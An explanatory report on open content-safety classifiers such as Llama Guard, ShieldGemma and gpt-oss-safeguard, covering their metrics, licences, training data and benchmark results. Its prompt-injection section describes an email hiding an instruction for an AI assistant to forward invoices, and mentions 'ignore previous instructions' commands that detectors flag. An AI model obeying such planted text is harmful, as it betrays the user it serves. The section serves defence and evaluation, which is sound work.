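# Openly Released Content-Safety Classifiers: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Their Successors

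## What open safety classifiers are and why they are released

A content-safety classifier is a model that reads a message to or from a chatbot and labels it as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy, the written rules on what content is acceptable. Most policies are divided into harm categories such as hate, self-harm or illegal weapons, which together form a taxonomy. Companies had run such classifiers on their own servers for years. In December 2023 Meta published the weights (the trained parameters) of Llama Guard, which let anyone who accepted its licence download, run and further train it. Google followed with ShieldGemma in 2024 and OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Many papers call these classifiers guard models or guardrails.

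### Where the classifier sits

An operator can use a safety classifier to check the user's message before it reaches the chatbot (prompt classification), the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user (response classification), or both. If the classifier flags the user's message, the surrounding software can block it. The two checks can disagree because a chatbot sometimes gives a harmful answer to an innocent question and often refuses a harmful one.

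OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, has both a prompt layer and an image layer. OpenAI tests them on pictures that a grader judged to violate its policy. It computes the share that each layer caught, the share that at least one layer caught, and the share that the prompt layer caught but the image layer missed, which measures what prompt filtering adds.

In refusal training, the developer trains the chatbot itself on examples of declining, so the behaviour ends up in the same weights as everything else the chatbot does. Changing what it refuses takes more training, which can disturb other behaviour. A classifier is a separate program, so an operator can replace it, make it stricter or use it with several chatbots, but it adds computation and some delay to every message. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on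 openness held by Mozilla and Columbia University, note that developers can often add filters without reworking the rest of their pipeline. They also think this convenience has a drawback, because it keeps attention on individual users and away from the companies that deploy AI at scale.

### How to measure one

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system treats a message as unsafe. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 100 of them harmful, and the operator tries two thresholds.

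| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 40 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| Precision (share of flagged messages that are harmful) | 80/120 = 0.67 | 55/60 = 0.92 |
| Recall (share of harmful messages flagged) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| False positive rate (share of harmless messages flagged) | 4.4% | 0.6% |

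F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The two F1 scores are close, but the operator of a homework helper and the operator of a crisis line would choose different columns. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUPRC. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. For a classifier that scores messages at random, the AUPRC is about equal to the share of harmful messages in the test, which is 0.10 here.

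Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages are harmful, the classifier at the lower threshold, with its 80% recall and 4.4% false positive rate, flags 8 harmful messages and about 44 harmless ones. Precision drops from 0.67 to 0.15, even though the classifier is the same. Test sets tend to contain a much larger share of harmful material than real traffic does, so precision is usually higher on a benchmark than in real use.

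### The tools before December 2023

Developers who wanted a filter in 2023 mostly used one built for moderating online comments. They accessed it through an API, which let them send text to a company's servers and get an assessment back.

The best known was Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It launched in 2017, was free, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It scores short texts for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion, and for related attributes such as threats and insults. In 2023, OpenAI's Moderation API returned a probability for each of eleven categories, including harassment, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covered four categories (hate, sexual content, violence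 and self-harm) and returned a whole-number severity grade for each.

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) found four faults in these tools as chatbot filters. None separated the user's messages from the chatbot's, although the two carry different risks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. Each tool enforced a fixed policy. Each was available only through an API, so outsiders could not fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). All of them used small models that were less capable than the large language models that had appeared by then.

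Fixed policies hurt performance most visibly on Meta's test prompts about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, where the OpenAI API reached an AUPRC of 0.085 and Perspective 0.110. Neither tool had a category for drugs. Meta wrote the test to its own taxonomy, so it is weak evidence of how well the two tools did the jobs they were built for. The choice of threshold also affects the results. Over all of Meta's test prompts, the OpenAI API had a respectable AUPRC of 0.764, but at a threshold of 0.5 its recall was only 0.25, with precision of 0.87. A developer who used that threshold would have missed three in four harmful prompts, many of which a lower threshold would have caught.

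Two of the four complaints did not apply to GPT-4, which was a large model and could be given any policy in its instructions. Inan and colleagues tested it on the same prompts and measured recall of 0.95 and precision of 0.72. But in 2023 GPT-4 was also available only through an API, so developers could not keep a copy of the model. It returned no probability score, so the researchers could not compute its AUPRC and developers had no threshold to adjust.

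### The case for openness

Meta released Llama Guard as part of Purple Llama, a project for openly available safety tools and tests. The name comes from security, where a "purple team" combines the attacking red team with the defending blue team. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) described the aim as levelling the playing field for developers and standardising how they use safety tools. The first release paired the classifier with a set of cybersecurity tests. Meta recommended, but did not require, that developers filter every input and output of their models.

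Inan and colleagues also gave a more practical reason, that developers would no longer depend on paid APIs with limited bandwidth. Avoiding dependence is a stronger reason than saving money, since Perspective was free and OpenAI's moderation endpoint still is. A downloaded classifier, whatever its defects, will give the same scores next year, while a hosted one can change or close. Perspective has become the standard example. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers that users could pin. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, with a later version of the API, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark also changed. Jigsaw will close the service on 31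 December 2026 and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Open weights also let an operator adapt the classifier. A medical service and a children's game need different rules on drugs or sex, and each can fine-tune the model on its own examples. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also allow some adaptation without training, because the operator supplies the policy as part of the model's input. Hartmann and colleagues accept this as an improvement but point out that it lets whoever writes the policy text define harm, and that people track versions of that text no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. An operator who wants repeatable results has to archive the policy along with the weights.

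Another reason to release a classifier's weights is to allow outside scrutiny. Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases by sending it sentences, but they could not find out why it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Weights make some further investigation possible, and François and colleagues add that access to a model's raw output scores allows measurements such as AUPRC, which several closed services rule out. Outsiders still cannot learn from the weights who labelled the training examples or what instructions the labellers had, which is what Hartmann and colleagues would examine first.

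Shared standards are a more mixed benefit. Meta adopted a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, for later versions of Llama Guard, which makes results easier to compare. But MLCommons also based an early safety benchmark on Llama Guard's verdicts, and this kind of reliance can hide a classifier's errors. According to Hartmann and colleagues, developers used Perspective both to clean training data and to grade the resulting models, so its mistakes went unnoticed at both stages. An operator who uses Llama Guard for both filtering and evaluation runs the same risk.

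The nonprofit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) was set up to address small organisations' lack of safety tools. It came out of Columbia University and launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox among the founding partners and reported more than $27 million raised for the first four years. Mozilla's *ROOST* described many startups, nonprofits and governments as lacking even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. A classifier alone would not fill that gap, because somebody still has to act on what it flags. ROOST therefore maintains Osprey, a rules engine for detecting abuse, and Coop, a console where staff review flagged material, alongside a "Model Community" that distributes open safety models. In July 2026, Mila, the Montreal AI institute,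 and ROOST released an early open-source classifier meant to stop chatbots from encouraging young people towards suicide (Mila, 2026).

Most of these advocates have a stake in open release. Meta wanted developers to build on Llama, and ROOST's president, Camille François, is the lead author of the Columbia proceedings. The Perspective episode is better evidence because Hartmann and colleagues come mainly from universities and public research institutes and are also critical of open classifiers.

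### Degrees of openness

"Open" can refer to the weights, the licence, the training data, the policy or the evaluation results, and a developer may publish some of these and withhold the rest. For the first Llama Guard, Meta released the weights, short descriptions of its six harm categories, and test scores. It did not release the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses it used for training and testing. Meta referred to publicly available datasets in its announcement, but only the prompts came from one, a public Anthropic dataset. An internal Llama model wrote the responses, and Meta's own staff labelled them.

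Licences differ more than the label "open" suggests. Meta's community licences allow commercial use with conditions. Under the Llama 3.2 version, anyone who distributes the model must keep an attribution notice, and every user must follow an acceptable use policy. Developers who distribute a model they built using Llama must begin its name with "Llama".

Llama Guard 3 Vision judges prompts that combine text with an image. Its licence grants no rights to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* repeats this clause, which covers all multimodal Llama 3.2 models. End users of finished products are exempt, so a Berlin startup may not run the classifier itself, but its employees may use an American product that contains it. Meta kept the same exclusion for the multimodal models in Llama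 4.

Google's Gemma terms, which cover ShieldGemma, also permit commercial use and redistribution. They forbid a list of uses, require redistributors to impose the same restrictions on recipients, and reserve Google's right to restrict use that it believes breaks the terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Redistributors must include the licence, preserve notices and mark the files they changed, and users receive rights to the contributors' relevant patents. Apache 2.0 is the easiest of the three for a company that wants to build a classifier into a product with little ongoing attention to licensing.

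Developers can publish a classifier's evaluation results while restricting access to the classifier itself. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Older systems compare an upload with digital fingerprints of known images, while this one estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. It is free, but only for organisations that apply and are approved. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Coop provides both functions for free.

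OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, explaining how it built and tested the system and covering training data, demographic performance, trials with partners and known limitations. ROOST calls it the first model card for any classifier of this kind. Its most important finding, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, is that the main detection signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. That is a recall of 0.61, which means it missed nearly four in ten of those images. Competing systems may be better or worse, but their makers publish no such figures, and many downloadable classifiers come with less information about which groups they fail. Two of the paper's five authors come from ROOST, which OpenAI helped to found,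 so their praise deserves some discount, though the disparity they report does not. Outsiders cannot easily rerun the test because possessing the images is a crime in most countries, but a safety team can still use the numbers to set thresholds and plan human review.

### Leaving the classifier out

Operators don't have to use these classifiers. Someone who runs an open-weight chatbot on their own machine can quickly delete the call to the classifier, and a person who wants the chatbot for fraud or harassment will do so. Publishing the classifier may even help people who attack other operators' systems, since they can study it for as long as they like.

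The reply is that these tools are for operators who want protection. François and colleagues distinguish systems built to do harm from general-purpose systems that users misuse or that fail by accident. A classifier is useful in the second case, because the operator wants to prevent the harm. A school that deploys a tutoring bot, for example, has good reason to keep its filter on. ROOST claims that there are many such operators, a "coalition of the willing" that would detect and report abuse if it had the means. It points out that a few companies make most reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing. A shortage of tools could explain that pattern, but indifference would explain it equally well, and the reports concern abuse images, not chatbots. The reply is a good enough argument for giving away classifiers, but it does not show that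 a powerful chatbot is safe to release because a classifier exists for it, since the operators who pose the greatest danger will not install one.

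## Llama Guard and its successors

Meta built the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, to judge conversations. Operators can rewrite its policy without retraining the model, but Meta's evidence on how well it follows a rewritten policy is mixed.

### Input and output

Each input contains guidelines, a type of classification, a conversation and an output format. Inan and colleagues illustrate these with an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

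| | Checking the prompt | Checking the response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of classification | Look for unsafe content in the user's messages | Look for unsafe content in the chatbot's messages |
| Guidelines | Numbered categories, such as O3 for criminal planning | The same |
| Conversation | The question about the tiger | The question and the chatbot's suggestion |
| Output format | "Safe" or "unsafe" on the first line; if unsafe, the violated categories on the second | The same |
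| **Llama Guard's output** | safe | unsafe, O3 |

For each category in the guidelines, Meta wrote out what a chatbot should not do and what it can do. Under criminal planning, for example, it should not help people commit theft or kidnapping, but it can explain how such crimes happen if the explanation is too general to follow as a plan. The operator leaves the chatbot's answer out of the conversation when checking a prompt, but includes the question when checking an answer, because an answer like "yes, about twenty of them" can't be judged without the question.

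Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as the classifier's score. Users who need only the score can save time by stopping the model after one token.

### Categories and training

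Meta's labellers sorted 13,997 conversations, each with one prompt and one response, into six harm categories or "safe".

| Category | What it covers | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Help with violence, slurs, calls for discrimination | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | Erotic text, urging someone to perform sex acts | 283 | 347 |
| Criminal planning | Theft, arson, kidnapping and other crimes that fit no other category | 3,915 | 4,292 |
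| Guns and illegal weapons | Illegally making, buying or using weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Regulated or controlled substances | Illegally producing, selling or taking drugs, alcohol or tobacco | 566 | 581 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging self-harm or explaining methods | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | | 7,228 | 6,550 |

Unsafe responses outnumber unsafe prompts by 678, so at least 678 conversations pair a safe prompt with an unsafe response, which a classifier given only the prompts would miss.

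Inan and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of the conversations to fine-tuning and kept the rest for testing. Fine-tuning took 500 steps, about one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight GPUs. This is a small training run for a language model, and many outside groups could afford to repeat it with their own data.

Some categories have very few examples. Criminal planning makes up 58% of the unsafe prompts, and self-harm makes up 1.3%. A random quarter of the 89 self-harm prompts is about 22, so one changed verdict would move the measured recall by four or five percentage points. Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.842 on these prompts is therefore a rough estimate. The classifier also had few examples from which to learn this category's demanding rule. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer that does not direct them to health resources counts as unsafe, even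 if it is entirely supportive.

The model also had to learn to use the list of categories it was given. Suppose a training conversation about theft is labelled "unsafe, O3", where O3 is criminal planning. Sometimes the researchers deleted a few irrelevant categories from the guidelines, such as sexual content, and kept the label. At other times they deleted criminal planning and changed the label to "safe". Since the same conversation could be safe or unsafe, the model could get the label right only by checking the conversation against the list. The researchers also shuffled the numbering to keep the model from memorising the codes, so criminal planning might be O3 in one example and O5 in the next.

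An operator who doesn't object to talk of drugs can therefore delete that category and expect the classifier to stop flagging it. Indirect evidence supports this. To measure performance on each category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the guidelines and counted every other kind of harmful message as safe. Llama Guard's AUPRC on prompts was 0.944 for controlled substances and 0.927 for criminal planning, but only 0.692 for sexual content. However, Llama Guard had been trained on all of these categories. Following a description of a harm it has never seen is harder, and the deletions did not train it to do that.

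### Results on three test sets

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the OpenAI and Perspective APIs on Meta's held-out conversations and on two public datasets. For the public datasets, they replaced Meta's categories in the guidelines with each dataset's own.

| AUPRC | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
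| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Meta's test set strongly favours Llama Guard. The test and training conversations came from the same collection, and the same team labelled both under one policy that neither API enforces. The scores of 0.945 and 0.953 are good evidence that a small language model can learn one company's policy from about 10,500 examples, but weak evidence of which classifier is better in general.

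OpenAI's dataset gives the advantage to OpenAI's API instead, since OpenAI labelled the 1,680 examples under the policy that the API enforces. Llama Guard scored 0.837 on it with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. When the researchers also added two to four examples of each category, including harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, it reached 0.872, above the API's 0.856. The examples therefore added 0.025, compared with 0.010 from switching to OpenAI's categories. Most of the score seems to come from overlap between what Meta and OpenAI consider harmful. An operator with a more unusual policy can expect a weaker result and would benefit from writing examples as well as rules.

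Llama Guard scored lower on OpenAI's dataset when it had to name the right category as well as judge whether content was safe. This was partly because Meta's taxonomy groups hate, threats and violence together, which OpenAI's treats as separate categories.

ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real exchanges between users and chatbots, provides the fairest comparison because none of the three classifiers was trained on it. Llama Guard scores 0.038 higher than the next best, but all three perform poorly.

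The researchers then fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it, and did better when both had the same amount. This is the paper's strongest result for anyone who wants to adapt the classifier, because labelling is expensive and starting from Llama Guard may require only a fifth as many labels, at least for a policy about as close to Meta's as ToxicChat's is.

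### The MLCommons categories

Meta released a new version with each generation of its Llama models.

| Version | Built from | Categories | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (December 2023) | Llama 2 7B | 6 | English text |
| Llama Guard 2 (April 2024) | Llama 3 8B | 11 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Text in eight languages |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (2024) | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Text, on phones and other small devices |
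| Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) | Llama 3.2 11B | 13 | English text with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) | Llama 4 Scout | 14 | Text in eight languages, with several images |

The largest policy change came with version 2, when Meta replaced its own six categories with eleven based on the MLCommons hazard list. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* documentation lists new categories for child exploitation, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. Drugs and guns no longer have their own categories and are instead examples of non-violent crime. The self-harm category now covers content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm, and no longer requires pointing people to health resources. An operator who upgraded without reading the new policy would have changed the product's content rules without knowing it.

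The specialised advice category is the most likely to cause trouble, because it forbids any specialised financial, medical or legal advice. If a health service left it in the guidelines, the classifier would flag its chatbot's most useful answers.

*Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, a page from the hosting company Featherless, reports an F1 score of 0.915 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.665 for the first Llama Guard. The first Llama Guard scored 0.872 on prompts labelled under its own policy, so the change of policy probably explains much of the gap.

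Version 3 added categories for defamation, false information about elections, and abuse of code interpreters (the tools with which a chatbot runs programs). It also added support for French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. To reduce false alarms, Meta trained it on harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card reports an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4.0% on English responses, compared with 0.877 and 8.1% for version 2. Across the other languages, recall on responses drops from 0.931 to 0.805. The 1B version is small enough to run on a phone, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* directs operators to the 8B version for detecting code interpreter abuse.

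Llama Guard 3 Vision classifies a question about an image, or the chatbot's answer to one, but not an image alone. On Meta's test it caught 92% of harmful answers but only 62% of harmful prompts. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* card attributes the gap to ambiguous prompts. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means. The answer usually makes that clear, so Meta recommends checking responses in such cases.

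### Llama Guard 4 and the cost of false alarms

Llama Guard 4 combines the 8B and Vision versions in one 12-billion-parameter model that fits on a single GPU. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer of Scout, every token passes through a shared network and whichever of sixteen other networks a router selects. Meta removed the routers and the sixteen selectable networks in each layer, then fine-tuned the remaining model on the version 3 data plus new multilingual and multi-image examples.

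NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces Meta's test results from the model card. On chatbot answers in English, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%. Meta also lists the changes from Llama Guard 3, which imply that version 3 had a recall of 65%, a false positive rate of 14% and an F1 of 53% on the same test. However, version 3's own model card lists an F1 of 94% and a false positive rate of 4%.

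The model had not changed, so the test must have changed. The newer results weight thirteen categories equally, so rare and difficult ones count for more, and the test items may also be harder. Meta published neither test set, so outsiders cannot check this. The comparison between versions 3 and 4 is still informative because it uses the same test for both, but operators cannot reliably predict error rates in a real product from either card.

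Even so, the newer figures are better for planning because they are less favorable. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in English and 100 of them are harmful. At 69% recall, Llama Guard 4 catches 69 and misses 31. At a false positive rate of 11%, it also flags 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless answers. Only 69 of its 1,158 flags, or about 6%, are correct, so a reviewer would read about 17 flagged answers for each harmful one. Software that blocked flagged answers automatically would block about one harmless answer in nine.

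Based on its 2024 figures, version 3 would catch 93 harmful answers and raise 396 false alarms. That is better, but still only 19% of its flags would be correct. At Llama Guard 4's recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.7% for half the flags to be correct.

False alarms may be less common in real traffic than in safety tests, which developers often fill with harmless messages that look harmful. Most people's questions about recipes or spreadsheets look nothing like those messages. An operator can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful answers. It makes sense to run the classifier on a sample of the product's own traffic, without blocking anything, and count the false alarms before deciding how the product should respond to a flag.

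Outside English text, Llama Guard 4's main problem is that it misses harmful content. Its recall is 43% across the seven other languages, two points lower than version 3's, and 41% for prompts with a single image. For prompts with several images, recall is 61%, 20 points higher than version 3's, but version 3 accepts only one image, so Meta gave it only the last of each set. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for version 4 warns that the classifier does not support AI-generated images, a serious gap for a product that lets users upload pictures in 2026. For defamation, intellectual property and elections, where a correct verdict can depend on recent facts, Meta recommends more complex systems if the stakes are high.

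### Prompt injection

All these versions look for harmful subject matter, such as violence, sex or drugs, but some attacks on chatbots contain none. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone might send an email with a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to forward the recipient's invoices to a certain address. When the recipient asks an assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant may follow that instruction.

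Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained in December 2023 that Meta had neglected prompt injection in Purple Llama. The only mention he found, in a 27-page guide to responsible use, described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. That describes jailbreaking, in which users try to get a chatbot to break its own safety rules, whereas in prompt injection the user may be the victim. Willison guessed that Meta said so little because its researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix the problem. The Llama Guard paper mentions prompt injection in one sentence, only to warn that such an attack could alter the classifier's verdicts.

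Meta later built separate classifiers for these attacks. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation correctly defines prompt injection as exploiting untrusted text that an application places in the model's input, and distinguishes it from jailbreaking. The two classifiers have 86 million and 22 million parameters, far fewer than Llama Guard. They don't take a policy as input, and they label text "benign" or "malicious". Each reads up to 512 tokens at a time, so an operator has to split longer documents and scan each piece. Meta released them in April 2025 with Llama Guard 4 and LlamaFirewall, which, SecurityWeek reported, coordinates several guard models to stop prompt injections, insecure code and risky plug-in interactions.

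Prompt Guard addresses Willison's complaint about neglect better than it addresses his guess. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks, and it easily flags commands to ignore previous instructions. A request to forward some invoices is harder to classify because it might be exactly what the user wants, and a classifier can't determine that from the text alone. Meta advises operators to fine-tune Prompt Guard on data from their own application, which should help with attacks that look out of place there but would not help much with attacks that look normal.

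### Meta's closed and open models in 2026

Llama Guard depended on Meta's practice of publishing its language models. Meta briefly departed from that practice in 2026 with its new flagship model, Muse Spark, which was proprietary. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers the model's release in the Meta AI assistant. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the move to a proprietary model worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

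On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it trained on Muse Spark's outputs. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it was Meta's first open-weights release since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, and its first under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama terms. Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

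Meta released Muse Glimmer without a new Llama Guard. In the model card on Hugging Face, Meta recommends deploying Muse Glimmer with "additional guardrails" but does not name Llama Guard or any other classifier. It also does not identify the prompt and response filters it tested with the model. Meta's developer site still lists Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, as its current safety classifier.

The licences no longer match either. A company based in the European Union can run Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, but the exclusion for multimodal models in the Llama 4 terms appears to rule out Llama Guard 4. The company could still use the text-only versions of Llama Guard 3, or give Muse Glimmer a policy and ask it for verdicts, since Meta lists judging other models' outputs among its intended uses. But Muse Glimmer always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an operator who checks every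 message would have to generate that extra text each time.

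## ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard

Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard both take a written policy along with the message, as Llama Guard does. ShieldGemma computes a score from the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Writing out the reasoning takes longer, but OpenAI expects it to work better on rules that were not in the model's training data.

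### One question for each harm

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions, all fine-tuned from its Gemma 2 language models. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the smaller models for live filtering, where delay matters, and the larger ones for tasks such as grading another model's answers.

ShieldGemma's taxonomy has six harms: sexually explicit information, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. Llama Guard receives its list of categories at once, but ShieldGemma checks one harm per run. Its input contains the message, a short rule (for example, that the prompt must not express or seek hate based on race, religion or other listed traits) and a question asking whether the message violates that rule. To check a chatbot's answer, the operator also includes the user's question, as with Llama Guard.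 An operator checking for four harms runs the model four times and can use the highest score as the overall score.

The score for each harm is:

p = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL(Yes) is the log likelihood of "Yes", the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Yes" as its first word. LL(No) is the same for "No". T and α are settings the operator can change.

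Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40 and "No" a probability of 0.60, which correspond to log likelihoods of about −0.9 and −0.5. With T = 1 and α = 0, p is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.60) = 0.40. Raising α to 0.1 makes p 0.50/1.20 ≈ 0.42. With either value of α, the system allows the message at a threshold of 0.5 and flags it at 0.3. At a threshold of 0.41, it allows the message when α is 0 and flags it when α is 0.1.

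Raising α pulls every score towards 0.5, most strongly when the model gives both words a low probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.004 and "No" 0.006, p is 0.40 with α = 0 and 0.495 with α = 0.1. Raising T also pulls scores towards 0.5, but when α is 0 it never changes which of two messages scores higher. An operator should therefore set both values before choosing a threshold. Zeng and colleagues used T = 1 and α = 0 for their published results.

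### Synthetic training data

Logs of real conversations contain few harmful messages and raise privacy concerns, so Google generated most of its training data. Gemini, Google's main language model, listed sensitive topics for four harms (hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment) and kinds of text that people ask chatbots to write, such as emails and tweets. A language model then turned combinations of these into prompts. For hate speech, the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype" and the format "report" produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. The researchers had people label the data because a prompt generated for a harm might not contain it, and this one is hardly hate speech.

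This step produced 50,000 user prompts and 50,000 prompt-response pairs. A critic model then processed batches of examples and generated suggestions for making them more varied or more difficult, and another model used the suggestions to generate 20,000 new examples. The researchers added 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset, for a total of 134,000.

They then selected 15,000 examples for people to label. An earlier Gemma model estimated how likely each example was to violate a policy, and they favoured examples with estimates near 0.5, where a human label would improve the classifier most. They also kept 10% of the examples on which the model was confident, in case those estimates were wrong. To avoid near-duplicates, they used an algorithm that grouped the examples by meaning and drew from each group in turn.

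Three people rated each selected example, and the majority decided its label. The researchers used 10,500 examples for training, to match Llama Guard, and 4,500 for testing. Because the same procedure selected both sets, the test examples resemble the training examples and are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

To make the classifier fairer, the researchers also added copies of training examples with the identity terms swapped. A language model found words such as "Japanese" or "male" and rewrote the sentence with another term of the same kind, and people removed faulty rewrites. Each copy kept the original label, which trained the classifier to give the same classification whichever group a message named. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some classifications still change when a different group is named.

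### What "+10.8%" means

Google's headline result was a 10.8% improvement over Llama Guard on public benchmarks. This refers to the 9B model's average AUPRC on two datasets.

| AUPRC | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.778 | 0.833 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 | 0.845 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.886 | 0.811 | 0.849 |
| Llama Guard | 0.847 | 0.626 | 0.737 |
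| OpenAI API | 0.856 | 0.588 | 0.722 |

The difference between 0.845 and 0.737 is 10.8 points, or about 15% in relative terms. Most of it comes from ToxicChat, where ShieldGemma 9B leads by 15.6 points, compared with 6.0 on OpenAI's dataset. ToxicChat is again the better test, because the text in OpenAI's dataset comes from web pages rather than chatbots.

The results also suggest that most operators don't need the largest model. The 2B version is within two points of the others on average and costs far less to run.

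Zeng and colleagues also write that every ShieldGemma model beat every other model they compared, but in their own F1 results on ToxicChat, WildGuard, an open classifier with seven billion parameters, scored 0.708, ahead of ShieldGemma 2B (0.704) and 9B (0.694). The comparison also favoured ShieldGemma, because its F1 scores use whichever threshold worked best on the test data, which an operator would not know in advance. WildGuard gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it has no threshold to optimise.

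The researchers generated their synthetic data only in English. They trained ShieldGemma on all six harms but report results for four, because their test set contained only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity. They warn that the classifier may be too cautious and block useful answers, and that it may miss harm that depends on cultural context. They advise operators to adjust the thresholds for their own product. They also advise against chatting with ShieldGemma, since it can still generate ordinary text but has had no safety training for conversation.

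### ShieldGemma 2 and images

ShieldGemma 2, which Google released in 2025, has four billion parameters and classifies images. It comes with policies on sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore, and operators can write others. It calculates its score with the same formula as the first ShieldGemma. Unlike Llama Guard 3 Vision, it doesn't need text alongside an image, so it can check the output of an image generator.

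Gemini labelled the training data for ShieldGemma 2, whereas people had labelled the data for the first ShieldGemma. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) generated about 10,000 images per policy by combining topics, places and artistic styles, including a pointillist painting of a gunman in a Marrakech market. They also selected 120,000 real images from a web collection of about 10 billion, using a text classifier to find captions that hinted at a violation. They generated more images from descriptions on which the first ShieldGemma disagreed with a much larger Gemini-based judge. Without these borderline images, F1 fell by two to three points for dangerous content and violence.

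| F1 on Google's test images | Sexual | Dangerous | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6% | 93.7% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, before fine-tuning | 82.5% | 84.2% | 80.1% |
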